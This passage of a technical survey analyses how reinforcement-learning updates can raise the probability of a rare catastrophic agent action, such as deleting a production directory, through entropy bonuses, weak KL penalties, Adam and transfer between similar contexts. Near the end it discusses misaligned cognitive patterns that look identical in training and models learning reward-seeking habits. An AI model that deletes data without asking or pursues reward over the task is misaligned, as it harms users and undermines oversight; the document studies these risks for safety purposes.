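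The 2021 paper measures this tendency with a *committal rate*, which is how fast the total probability of all other actions shrinks if the policy samples one action forever. Under plain softmax policy gradient, that probability shrinks like $1/t$. Its sum over time steps is infinite, so the policy eventually samples another action. Under the natural gradient, it shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the policy may never sample another action. Mei and colleagues use this to explain why PPO, which they trace back to the natural gradient, is sensitive to its random seed. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to PPO or GRPO as used on language models, because their first step on a fresh batch follows the plain gradient.

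For the plain update, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a policy with any constant learning rate converges to the best action with probability one. The theorem covers bounded, noisy rewards and assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. The central step shows by contradiction that the policy can't end up sampling only one action forever. If it took only action $i$ from some point on, the probabilities of the other actions would have a finite sum over time, and this sum would limit how far any logit could move. But with bounded logits, every action keeps at least some fixed positive probability, so the policy would keep sampling all of them.

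The policy therefore samples at least two actions infinitely often. If there are only two actions, it samples the bad one infinitely often even as that action's probability tends to zero. With three or more, the lemma doesn't identify which ones are sampled infinitely often, so a catastrophic action may or may not be among them.

These convergence results offer little reassurance when even one occurrence is unacceptable. They describe the limit of a probability, but the expected number of catastrophes is the sum of that probability over training. If the probability falls as $1/t$, the sum is infinite. The theorem also assumes unlimited training, so it guarantees nothing about a finite run that never samples the deletion.

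Bounds on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, apply to finite runs. In the two-action example, regret grows logarithmically with time. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a regret bound of order $k\log(k)\log(n)/\eta$ for $k$ actions over $n$ steps. The bound requires a learning rate $\eta$ of order $\Delta_{\min}^2/(\Delta_{\max}\log n)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest reward gaps.

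A catastrophic action makes $\Delta_{\max}$ very large. If the smallest gap is 0.1 and the harm is a million, the permitted rate is around $10^{-8}$, before constants and the division by $\log n$. The regret bound then grows in proportion to the harm of one catastrophe, so it can't rule out a first catastrophe.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves convergence for every fixed learning rate, however large, in a continuous-time version of the problem. But Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, notes that the logarithmic bound on regret can fail once the rate exceeds the gap between the two best actions.

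### Entropy bonuses

Policy gradients tend to use up a policy's randomness. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found this tendency in many of the leading objectives, and also found that numerical precision affects it strongly. The usual measure is the entropy $H=-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j$, in units called nats. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action. Developers who want to keep some randomness add $\tau H$ to the quantity that training maximizes, which moves the logit of $b$ by

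$$\Delta z_b=\eta\tau\,\pi_b\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\pi_b}-H\Big).$$

The bonus raises the logit of any action whose probability is below $e^{-H}$, whatever that action does. For a one-in-a-million action the logarithm is 13.8. With two actions, the bonus and the reward together give

$$\Delta\ln\pi_b\approx2\eta\,\pi_b\Big(\tau\ln\frac{1}{\pi_b}-\Delta\Big),$$

and the two forces balance at about $\pi_b=e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. With $\Delta=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ the balance point is $4.5\times10^{-5}$. If offline suppression had brought the action down to $10^{-6}$, the bonus would eventually make it 45 times as likely, even though the exact gradient takes the bad reward fully into account. With $\tau=0.01$ the balance point is about $10^{-44}$ and has no practical importance.

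Mei and colleagues (2020) proved that exact gradients with an entropy bonus converge to this kind of balance exponentially fast. That rate describes the late stage, but the first doubling from $10^{-6}$ in the example takes about seven million steps.

In a sampled run, only half of the formula may apply. If the software computes entropy from the policy's full list of probabilities, the bonus pushes up the probability of deletion even when deletion is never sampled, but the reward term applies only when the policy deletes something. The bonus also raises rare actions indirectly, by evening out the ordinary ones. When it flattens a 90–10 split between two ordinary actions into an even one, a very rare third action becomes two-thirds more likely because the softmax denominator shrinks. Unlike the direct push, this gain doesn't slow down as the third action gets rarer, but it stops once the split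 is even.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a modified advantage to keep a policy from becoming deterministic. With it, a tabular policy converges to probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. In the post's experiment, a tiny transformer played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past moves. Trained with PPO, it quickly learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, while with the modified version it kept a mixed strategy that varied from trial to trial.

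A commenter objected with the example of a warehouse task that gives a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. A policy with probabilities proportional to $e^r$ would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions, so it is better for the probability of such an action to collapse.

### KL penalties

Another common addition is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, $\sum_j\pi_j\ln(\pi_j/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},j})$. With the current policy in front, as here, this is the reverse KL. If offline suppression shaped the reference, the penalty ought to defend it, and its gradient does have the right sign:

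$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_b}=\pi_b\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_b}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},b}}-\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

When $b$ has risen well above its reference probability, the bracket is positive and the penalty lowers the logit. But the bracket is multiplied by $\pi_b$, so the decrease is tiny while $b$ is still rare. Suppose the probability of deletion has risen from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. With two actions, $\beta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, an exact KL penalty acting alone would take roughly 75,000 steps to halve that probability.

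The change barely affects the divergence itself. The table shows what happens when a deletion with a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ becomes more likely and the probabilities of all other actions shrink by a common factor.

| New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that eight samples include a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.000014 | 0.008% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.00036 | 0.08% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.0059 | 0.8% |
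| $10^{-2}$ | 0.082 | 7.7% |

A thousandfold increase in the risk of deletion adds 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. At $\beta=0.01$, this lowers the training objective by 0.00006, which almost any gain in reward outweighs. If training mistakenly rewards deletion 0.1 more than the alternatives, the odds of deletion at the penalized optimum are $e^{0.1/0.01}$, or about 22,000, times higher, and its probability rises to about 2%.

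In practice the penalty is often weaker still, because the trainer estimates it from samples. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference can enter through the advantage of each sampled output. An unsampled deletion then contributes no term. It only affects the log-ratio of the other actions, which is about −0.001 when deletion's probability has risen to $10^{-3}$. The average of plain log-ratios over a sample without deletions is therefore slightly negative, although the true divergence is positive. Since all the ordinary actions have the same log-ratio in this example, subtracting a group mean removes even this small effect.

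Once the policy does sample a deletion, its log-ratio of 6.9 produces a noticeable penalty. This kind of estimate has no samples from contexts that training never visits.

Some recipes, such as DAPO, drop the KL penalty and rely on clipping. Zhu and colleagues show that each on-policy step is limited to a small KL divergence even with $\beta=0$. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so selectively, but the limit constrains rare actions only weakly. A step limited to 0.0001 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action more than thirtyfold.

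### Predicting entropy from covariance

Researchers have also tried to predict how fast a policy loses its randomness. For a softmax policy, a small change in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(\ln\pi,\ \Delta z),$$

where the covariance weights each action by its probability. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this relation and adds that the covariance is mostly positive during training, because likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Entropy therefore falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, developed the account for language models. Under plain policy gradient the logit change is $\eta\pi A$, so the entropy change becomes $-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\ln\pi,\pi A)$. Under the natural gradient,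 $A$ replaces $\pi A$.

As in the single-context analysis, rewarding likely actions concentrates the policy and rewarding unlikely ones spreads it out. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the threshold between the two at a probability of $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. Its derivation changes one logit and holds the rest fixed, so when the rewarded token's probability rises, every other token's probability falls by the same proportion. When the rewarded action is uncommon, this simplification gives the wrong sign for the change in a very rare action's probability, which rises because the full gradient also lowers the dominant action's logit.

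Cui and colleagues based two methods on this account, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found less support for the formula itself. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in five configurations and recorded the entropy change and both covariances throughout. The rank correlations between them were generally small. They suspect the optimizer, since the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, but they didn't test this by repeating the measurement with plain steps. The derivation also assumes a separate logit for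 every context and action, which a neural network would violate with any optimizer.

The broad claim that rewards concentrate the policy and penalties spread it held up better, at least on average. The model's entropy was about 0.37 nats per token before training and fell to 0.018 under GRPO with four updates per batch. Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages lowered it to 0.015, while training only on tokens with non-positive advantages raised it to 0.88.

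Average entropy is a poor way to detect a rise in the probability of one dangerous action, though. In a context with a single dominant alternative, raising the probability of deletion from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ adds about 0.008 nats of entropy there, which would be too small to notice in an average over thousands of tokens.

### What Adam does to very small gradients

The decay law assumes that a small gradient produces a small step, as it does in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, and its variant AdamW, break this link. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and then takes a step of

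$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ have the same magnitude, so the step is close to $\eta$ even when the gradient is small. The step shrinks noticeably only when the gradient is not much larger than $\epsilon$, which is $10^{-8}$ by default. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99% of a full step, and one of $10^{-10}$ produces 1%.

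For a steady push on a rare action, this replaces slow decay with exponential decay. In the two-action example with $\eta=0.1$, both logits would take full steps in opposite directions, halving the probability of $b$ every 3.5 steps. SGD would take five million steps to halve it from $10^{-6}$. Language-model learning rates are far lower, however. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, the peak in one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, halving the probability would take about 350,000 steps if the logits were stored directly. A real logit can move much faster because it depends on thousands of weights that all take such steps at once.

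Two recent papers demonstrate the effect in supervised training, where the model learns to predict the next token of a fixed text. If a token never occurs in the text, training slightly lowers its logit at every position. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) proves that this logit falls by exactly $\eta$ per step under sign descent, a relative of Adam that uses only the gradient's sign. Under SGD, the logit falls by $\eta$ times the token's probability, so the decrease shrinks as the probability does. Part of the fall is a shift common to many logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the logits of rare tokens also fall relative to those of common ones.

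Even tokens that do occur end up with too low a probability. When a token appears, its large gradient inflates $v$ and shrinks the upward step, while the small downward gradients between appearances produce relatively large steps. Kar calculates the resulting bias for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. If a token appears at regular intervals ten times as long as the averaging window of $v$, its probability settles at about 3% of its true frequency. In simulations where tokens appeared at random intervals, the bias was even larger.

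Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found the same drift in language models that they trained further on a new domain, such as Korean text. They froze different parts of the network to see which ones caused the loss of old abilities. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to tokens rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the loss in five of the six settings. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for only the output layer prevented 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings. Repairing the weights after training recovered less than 5% of the loss.

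There is good reason to doubt that on-policy training behaves this way. If it did, Adam would strongly suppress tokens that the policy never samples, whether harmless or catastrophic. But the push on an unsampled logit changes sign with the advantage, and under a group baseline the pushes within one context cancel. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam's momentum with each new gradient. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. These figures cover the whole network, so they could miss a steady drift in the few weights that control one rare token.

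Adam can also move a rare action's logit when the gradients have no steady sign. Suppose the logit receives tiny but nonzero gradients with random signs. Adam scales each update up to about $\eta$, so the logit wanders by roughly $\eta\sqrt t$ over $t$ steps. With a separately stored logit, $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, a typical deviation is 1, enough to multiply or divide the probability by about 2.7. Under SGD, random gradients of size $10^{-6}$ would move the same logit by about a millionth. SGD changes rare actions' logits slowly in both directions because their gradients are small, and Adam removes most of that protection.

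Developers could instead use SGD, which matched or beat AdamW in most of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 across six benchmarks after training with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW. SGD needed a much larger learning rate. The experiments measured accuracy on mathematics and code, so they don't show what either optimizer did to tokens the policy never sampled.

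## Theory for shared parameters: how an update in one context changes an action in another

A neural network uses the same parameters in every context, so rewarding a deletion in a scratch folder can make deletion more likely in a production directory that training never visits. For small parameter updates, one formula gives the direction and size of this effect.

### The kernel formula

A small parameter change alters the log-probability of action $b$ in context $x'$ by the inner product of that change with the gradient $\nabla\log\pi(b\mid x')$. Putting in the REINFORCE update gives

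$$\Delta\log\pi(b\mid x')\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(b\mid x'),\ \nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\big\rangle .$$

Each sample contributes its advantage times a kernel, which is the inner product of two gradients. If the kernel is positive, rewarding $a_i$ in $x_i$ makes $b$ more likely in $x'$. The formula contains neither the reward for $b$ in $x'$ nor the number of visits to $x'$.

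Ren and Sutherland's analysis splits the kernel into three factors. Write $\pi(x)$ for the list of action probabilities in context $x$, and $e_a$ for a list with a one at action $a$ and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the kernel equals

$$\big(e_b-\pi(x')\big)^{\top}\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\big(e_a-\pi(x)\big).$$

Ren calls the factors, from left to right, normalization, similarity and prediction gap. The prediction gap is the push on the logits in the training context, and it shrinks as the probability of $a$ approaches 1 there. The similarity matrix $\mathcal K$ contains the inner products between the logit gradients of the two contexts and carries the push from one to the other. Normalization converts the resulting logit changes into a change in log-probability. In experiments with handwritten digits, Ren found that the overall size of the similarity matrix stayed relatively stable during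 training, so a rough calculation can treat it as fixed.

The formula becomes simple if only the last layer of the network learns. The rest of the network turns a context into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the logit of action $a$ is $w_a\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w_a$ is that action's own list of weights. The kernel is then

$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\,\Big(\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi_b(x)-\pi_a(x')+\sum_c\pi_c(x)\,\pi_c(x')\Big).$$

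The term $\mathbf 1[a=b]$ is one if the two actions are the same and zero otherwise. When the two contexts are the same and the features have length one, the formula reduces to the softmax coupling of a single row.

Suppose that deletion is very rare in both contexts and that training rewards some other action $a$. The bracket is then $\sum_c\pi_c(x)\pi_c(x')-\pi_a(x')$, which can have either sign. If the agent runs the tests half the time and edits half the time in $x$, but runs the tests 90% of the time and edits 10% of the time in $x'$, the sum is 0.5. Rewarding edits in $x$ then gives a bracket of +0.4 and makes deletion more likely in $x'$, while rewarding test runs gives −0.4 and makes it less likely. An update that rewards another action in $x$ can therefore change the probability of deletion in $x'$ by changing the softmax denominator there.

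The effect is much larger when training rewards deletion itself in a context where it is common. With two actions and a tiny probability of deletion in $x'$, the bracket is about $2(1-\pi_b(x))$, which doesn't depend on $\pi_b(x')$. Transfer from another context is therefore about as strong for a one-in-a-million action as for a one-in-a-hundred action, whereas in a single context, the push on a rare action $b$ in a two-action policy shrinks in proportion to its probability.

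### A scratch folder and a production directory

Suppose an agent often works in a scratch folder of temporary files, where deleting everything is the right way to reset it. In a production directory, the same command would be catastrophic. The policy has two actions, deleting the files and leaving them alone. The feature vectors of the two contexts have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean that the last layer receives identical inputs.

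Every update in the scratch folder moves the difference between the two actions' weight vectors along $\phi(x)$. The log-odds of deletion in production therefore move by 0.8 times as much as the log-odds in the scratch folder. Because the features are fixed, this holds for steps of any size:

$$\frac{\text{new odds in production}}{\text{old odds in production}}=\left(\frac{\text{new odds in scratch}}{\text{old odds in scratch}}\right)^{0.8}.$$

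If training raises the probability of deletion in the scratch folder from 50% to 99%, the odds there rise from 1 to 99. With a similarity of 0.8, the odds of deletion in production grow by a factor of $99^{0.8}$, or about 40. This raises the probability of deletion in production from $10^{-6}$, where offline suppression had left it, to about $4\times10^{-5}$, although the policy has never acted there. The table gives the factor for other similarities.

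| Cosine similarity | Deletion reaches 99% in scratch | Deletion reaches 99.9% in scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 251 |
| 0.95 | 79 | 707 |

Softmax coupling does little to offset the effect of shared parameters on deletion in production. With features of length one and $\eta A=0.1$, the first rewarded deletion in the scratch folder raises the log-probability of deletion in production by 0.08. If training did visit production, a rewarded decision to leave the files alone would lower that log-probability by only $2\times10^{-7}$ through softmax coupling. About 510 rewarded deletions raise the probability of deletion in the scratch folder from 50% to 99%. Undoing their effect in production through softmax coupling alone would take nearly five million rewarded decisions to leave the files alone there.

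The example depends on the policy sampling deletion in at least one context. An action's weight vector changes when the policy samples that action, and also when it samples other actions, in proportion to the action's own probability. A group baseline cancels the second change, as it does in a single context. If the policy never samples an action in any context, the action's weights therefore stay the same, and its logit stays the same in every context as long as the features are fixed.

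Such an action's probability in production can now change only through the softmax denominator, which limits how far it can rise. Zabounidis and colleagues show, in the proof of their suppression theorem, that with linear logits an update leaves the sum of the logits unchanged in every context. The denominator is therefore smallest when the ordinary actions are equally likely. If production has two ordinary actions at 99.9% and 0.1%, evening them out would make deletion about 16 times as likely, which is the largest increase that transfer could cause. In a real network the features change too, so the probability may also change in other ways and may rise beyond this maximum.

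For a developer, this makes harmless uses of a dangerous command the main thing to look for in the training tasks. If a command is right in most contexts but disastrous in one, it gets rewarded repeatedly, and the effect carries over to the disastrous context to the extent that the contexts have similar representations at the last layer. There is less risk of this with a command that is wrong everywhere in training, because it has little chance of being rewarded.

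### When transfer lowers the probability

By the same arithmetic, if training penalizes deletion in the scratch folder until its probability falls from 50% to 1%, the odds of deletion in production fall by a factor of 40, from $10^{-6}$ to $2.5\times10^{-8}$. Whether transfer is harmful or protective depends on which behaviour training rewards in the contexts most similar to production.

Real training mixes the two. Suppose the tasks also include a staging server, a rehearsal copy of production where deletion counts as a mistake. Its features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with production and 0.7 with the scratch folder. Training raises the probability of deletion to 99% in the scratch folder and keeps it at its starting level on the staging server. Meeting both targets moves the weights towards the scratch folder's features and away from the staging server's. The odds of deletion in production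 then grow by a factor of 4.6 instead of 40. If production were closer to staging (0.95) and further from the scratch folder (0.6), the odds would fall by 44%. A penalty in a nearby context therefore protects production even if the policy never visits it, but the policy has to delete things on the staging server often enough for training to penalize the action.

Zabounidis and colleagues proved a theorem about downward transfer, which makes their game agents lose the staircase command. They call an action valid in a state if its preconditions hold and it is safe, so walking into lava is invalid. The theorem concerns an action $a$ that is invalid in every visited context but valid in an unvisited context $x^*$. They assume that all $n$ actions start out equally likely in $x^*$ and that the logits are linear in fixed features.

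The theorem needs two conditions. Under *invalid-action dominance*, the action is worse than some valid alternative by a positive margin in every visited context, so the exact gradient always lowers its logit there. Under *feature alignment*, the features of $x^*$ have a positive inner product with a weighted average of the visited features:

$$\phi(x^*)\cdot\mathbb E_x\big[c_t(x)\,\phi(x)\big]>0,\qquad c_t(x)=\pi_t(a\mid x)\,|A_t(x,a)| .$$

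Step $t$ then lowers the logit of $a$ in $x^*$ by $d_t$, which is $\eta$ times this inner product. With $D_T$ for the sum of these decreases over $T$ steps, the bound is

$$\pi_T(a\mid x^*)\le\frac{e^{-D_T}}{n}.$$

In the proof, the logits start equal and their sum stays fixed, so moving them apart can only increase the softmax denominator. The probability of $a$ therefore falls at least as fast as the exponential of its logit.

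Zabounidis and colleagues describe this suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, but the theorem only gives a bound that is exponential in $D_T$. Each $d_t$ contains the action's current probability in the visited contexts, so the decreases shrink as the action becomes rare there. With one visited context, two actions, a reward gap of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, ten thousand exact steps reduce the action's probability from 50% to about 0.05% in the visited context and, at a cosine similarity of 0.8, to about 0.23% in $x^*$. Both probabilities follow a power of the number of steps, with exponents of −1 and −0.8, so most of the suppression happens early. It can still be severe, and Zabounidis and colleagues measured a large early fall in the game Craftax.

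The theorem assumes exact gradients, which limits its value as a safeguard. If offline suppression has already reduced a deletion's probability to one in a million in the visited contexts, each $d_t$ is tiny, and a run that never samples the deletion gets almost none of even that small amount.

The other assumption is that all actions start out equally likely in $x^*$, which offline suppression also makes false. Suppose that in production the agent asks for confirmation 98% of the time, runs the command it was given 2% of the time, and deletes the directory with probability $10^{-6}$. Training in other contexts penalizes asking and slightly penalizes deleting. This training transfers to production, where it changes the logits by −2 for asking, +2.1 for running the command and −0.1 for deleting. The probability of deleting triples even though its logit fell, because asking supplied nearly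 all of the softmax denominator and its logit fell much more. Both conditions of the theorem can hold here.

For training with an entropy bonus, Zabounidis and colleagues also prove a lower bound on where the action's probability can settle. This helps if the action is a useful staircase command, but for a catastrophic command it would mean that the suppression stops. The proof relies on the bonus growing in $x^*$, but training makes no updates there. A floor still appears in the two-action example, because the bonus stops the decline in the visited context, which also stops the transfer to $x^*$.

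Both directions of transfer depend on how similarly the network represents the contexts. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict which actions are valid, which lowered the correlation between the features of valid and invalid states from about 0.8 to 0.4. In the scratch-folder example, the same drop would reduce the growth in the odds from a factor of 40 to a factor of six. It would also weaken any protection from penalties in other contexts.

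### When the action is punished in its own context

So far we have assumed that training never visits production. If it does, the policy sometimes samples a deletion there and receives a penalty, which works against the upward push from the scratch folder. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models these opposing effects to explain why language-model agents trained with GRPO keep making certain mistakes, such as repeating a step that has just achieved nothing.

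Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability $q$, and the mistake raises the chance of failing the task by $r$. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. The average attempt then already includes a loss of $qr$, so an attempt with the mistake does worse than average by $r-qr$. Multiplying by how often the mistake occurs gives its expected push, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

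$$-\,q\,r\,(1-q).$$

This is negative whenever the mistake does any harm. Many researchers blame persistent mistakes on the reward, because an attempt can succeed despite a bad step, which then shares the credit. Liu, Wu and colleagues reply that bad steps are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so training should remove them on average.

They also considered the squeezing effect as an explanation. With three actions, pushing down the worst action can raise the probability of a flawed but less bad one, but only if the worst action holds more than half of the probability. Even then, the good action's probability grows by a larger factor than the flawed one's, so exact updates within one context keep increasing the ratio of good to flawed behaviour. The remaining explanation is transfer from similar contexts, which the team also measured in the household game ALFWorld.

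They represent the transfer as a constant upward push $c$. The mistake becomes more likely while $c$ is larger than $qr(1-q)$ and less likely while it is smaller. The correction is strongest at $q=0.5$, where it equals $r/4$. If $c$ is below that, the two forces balance at

$$q=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4c/r}}{2}.$$

The lower balance is stable. Below it the push is larger than the correction and $q$ rises, and just above it the correction is larger and $q$ falls. For a small push, this balance is at about $c/r$. With $r=0.5$ and $c=0.01$, the agent settles at making the mistake about 2% of the time. The upper balance is unstable, and if $q$ starts above it, $q$ keeps rising towards 1. If $c$ exceeds $r/4$, there is no balance and $q$ rises towards 1 from any starting point.

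Liu, Wu and colleagues call probabilities below one half the "Safe Regime" and those above it the "Danger Zone". They recommend a cold start, which is supervised training that makes flawed actions rare before reinforcement learning begins. Offline suppression likewise makes deletion rare beforehand. But "safe" means only that the action's probability won't climb to 100%. At a probability of $10^{-6}$, the correction is about $10^{-6}r$, so almost any push from a similar context exceeds it and the probability starts to rise.

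If updates in other contexts make a penalized action more likely, its probability rises until the policy samples the action often enough for the penalty to matter. This is tolerable for a repeated step in a household game, but a catastrophic action has to happen before the penalty can have any effect. Suppose transfer raises the log-odds of deletion by 0.001 per step, and each step includes 100 choices in production. If the probability of deletion starts at $10^{-6}$, the expected number of deletions reaches one after about 2,400 steps, when the probability has grown elevenfold. Without transfer, the expected number over the same period would be 0.24.

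A larger penalty lowers the stable probability of a deletion but not the expected harm. The stable probability is about $c/r$, so the expected harm per decision is about $c$, whatever the size of the harm. With $c=0.01$ and a harm of one million, the policy settles at one deletion in 100 million decisions, an average harm of 0.01 per decision. This again assumes exact gradients. In a sampled run, the penalty has no effect before the first deletion.

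If training never visits production, there is no self-correction at all, and only the fading of the push limits the rise. The push does fade, because the good action in the similar context has less room to grow as it becomes common. Liu, Wu and colleagues work this out for a good action with probability $q_1$ and a flawed one with probability $q_2$ in a similar context. A fraction $\delta$ of each update transfers, and the good action helps $\xi$ times as much as the flawed one harms. The flawed action starts to decline once

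$$q_2(1-q_2)>\xi\,\delta\,q_1(1-q_1).$$

The rarer a flawed action is, the longer transfer keeps raising its probability. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\xi=1$, an ordinary mistake with a probability of 10% starts to decline fairly soon, when the good action reaches a probability of about 76%. A deletion with a probability of $10^{-6}$ doesn't start to decline until the good action reaches 99.9998%.

Their remedy resembles that of Zabounidis and colleagues. While the agent learns the task, it also learns to judge whether an action was good, which should separate the representations of good and bad actions and so reduce $\delta$. Since they don't expect this to remove transfer completely, they also collect the mistakes the model finds in its own work and add warnings about them to later prompts.

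### Convergence with linear features

The convergence theorems guarantee that a tabular policy converges to the best action. Shared features can break that guarantee even when the algorithm is given every action's reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a single context in which each action has its own feature vector and all actions share one weight vector $\theta$, so the sharing is between similar actions instead of similar contexts.

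In one of their examples, four actions have rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6. Their feature vectors, in the same order, are (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and an action's logit is the inner product of its features with $\theta$. Training starts at $\theta=(3,3)$, where the policy takes the worst action about 95% of the time. The exact gradient soon shifts probability to the second-best action, whose logit is $\theta_2$. The best action's logit is $-2\theta_2$, so any increase in $\theta_2$ lowers it by twice as much. The policy ends up earning 8, and the best action's probability goes to zero. A tabular policy with the same rewards and starting probabilities would eventually converge to the best action.

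Features are usually judged by their approximation error, which measures how closely a linear function of them can match the rewards. Lin and colleagues show that this error does not predict convergence. They built two examples with large errors and two with none, and in each pair, training always reaches the best action in one example but can get stuck in the other. The order of the actions matters more, and a key requirement for their guarantee is that some $\theta$ ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. This requirement isn't enough on its own, because it is also met in one of the examples where training can get stuck, whose features fit the rewards exactly.

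When the feature conditions hold, sampled updates also make the policy converge to the best action with any constant learning rate. If the learning rate is small enough for the problem, the expected shortfall in reward shrinks as $1/T$ over $T$ steps, as it does for a tabular policy. These theorems cover one context in which every action gets sampled from the current policy, so they give no guarantee for production if training never visits that context.

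The scratch-folder example fails for a different reason. Its two feature vectors point in different directions, so some choice of last-layer weights makes deletion nearly certain in the scratch folder and extremely rare in production. That policy would be right in both places, but no sample from production moves the weights toward it.

Sharing parameters between actions can also raise the probability of a never-sampled action, even within a single context. Suppose an agent can delete the scratch folder, delete the production directory, or leave everything alone. Each action has a feature vector of length one. The vectors for the two deletions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the vector for leaving everything alone is unrelated to them. Deleting the production directory is too improbable to be sampled. Training raises the probability of deleting the scratch folder from 50% to 99%.

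With a separate logit for each command and a group baseline, the probability of deleting the production directory would fall by 80%. With the shared features it rises by 25%, because its logit grows along with that of the similar command. The rise peaks at 44% when the probability of deleting the scratch folder reaches 90%. When that probability reaches 99.9%, the probability of deleting the production directory has returned to its starting value, and after that it falls. This happens because commands in the same context share a softmax denominator, so the growth of the similar command eventually lowers the probability of the dangerous one. When the scratch folder and the production directory are in separate contexts, learning to delete in the first increases only the deletion term in the second's denominator, so nothing brings the probability back down.

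### Traits that spread across contexts

Language models learn habits as well as commands, and one habit can affect thousands of contexts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Give each pair of prompt and output a fixed trait score $s$, for example 1 if the output deletes something without asking and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level then changes by exactly

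$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for networks as well as tables. In the production directory of the scratch-folder example, $\omega$ for deletion is about 40 and the trait level rises from $10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$. The equation isn't enough to explain why $\omega$ is about 40; that requires the kernel formula or a measurement.

Measuring the covariance from samples doesn't work for very rare traits. If a trait appears in one output in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,024 sampled outputs shows it, and the estimated change is then exactly zero. Forced scoring avoids this problem because it computes the deletion command's probability directly, before and after the update. The probability after divided by the probability before is $\omega$ for that command.

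*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* treats training as selecting among cognitive patterns, such as motives or ways of approaching tasks. The policy first draws a pattern, which then determines the probability of each action. In the post's main example, an aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions outside it. Runs that started with different shares of the two patterns had training curves that looked the same, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training.

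A habit's logit grows in proportion to its current share. Suppose a policy starts with a careless habit at 30%, a careful one at 20%, and a useless one at 50%, and the careless and careful habits earn the same reward. If training follows the exact gradient until the useless habit has fallen to 1%, the careless habit ends at 82% and the careful one at 17%. If only the careless habit ever deletes production data, the risk of deletion has grown by a factor of 2.7, even though no deletion was sampled. A policy that started with 20% careless and 30% careful would have become safer.

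That model has a single training task, so it can't show what happens when there are many. *Physics of RL*, another forum post, adds many environments with transfer between them. It examines when training produces reward-seeking, meaning that the trained model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. In each environment, the trained model either reasons this way or relies on a local skill that works there. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. Reward-seeking spreads as long as it does better than the local skill.

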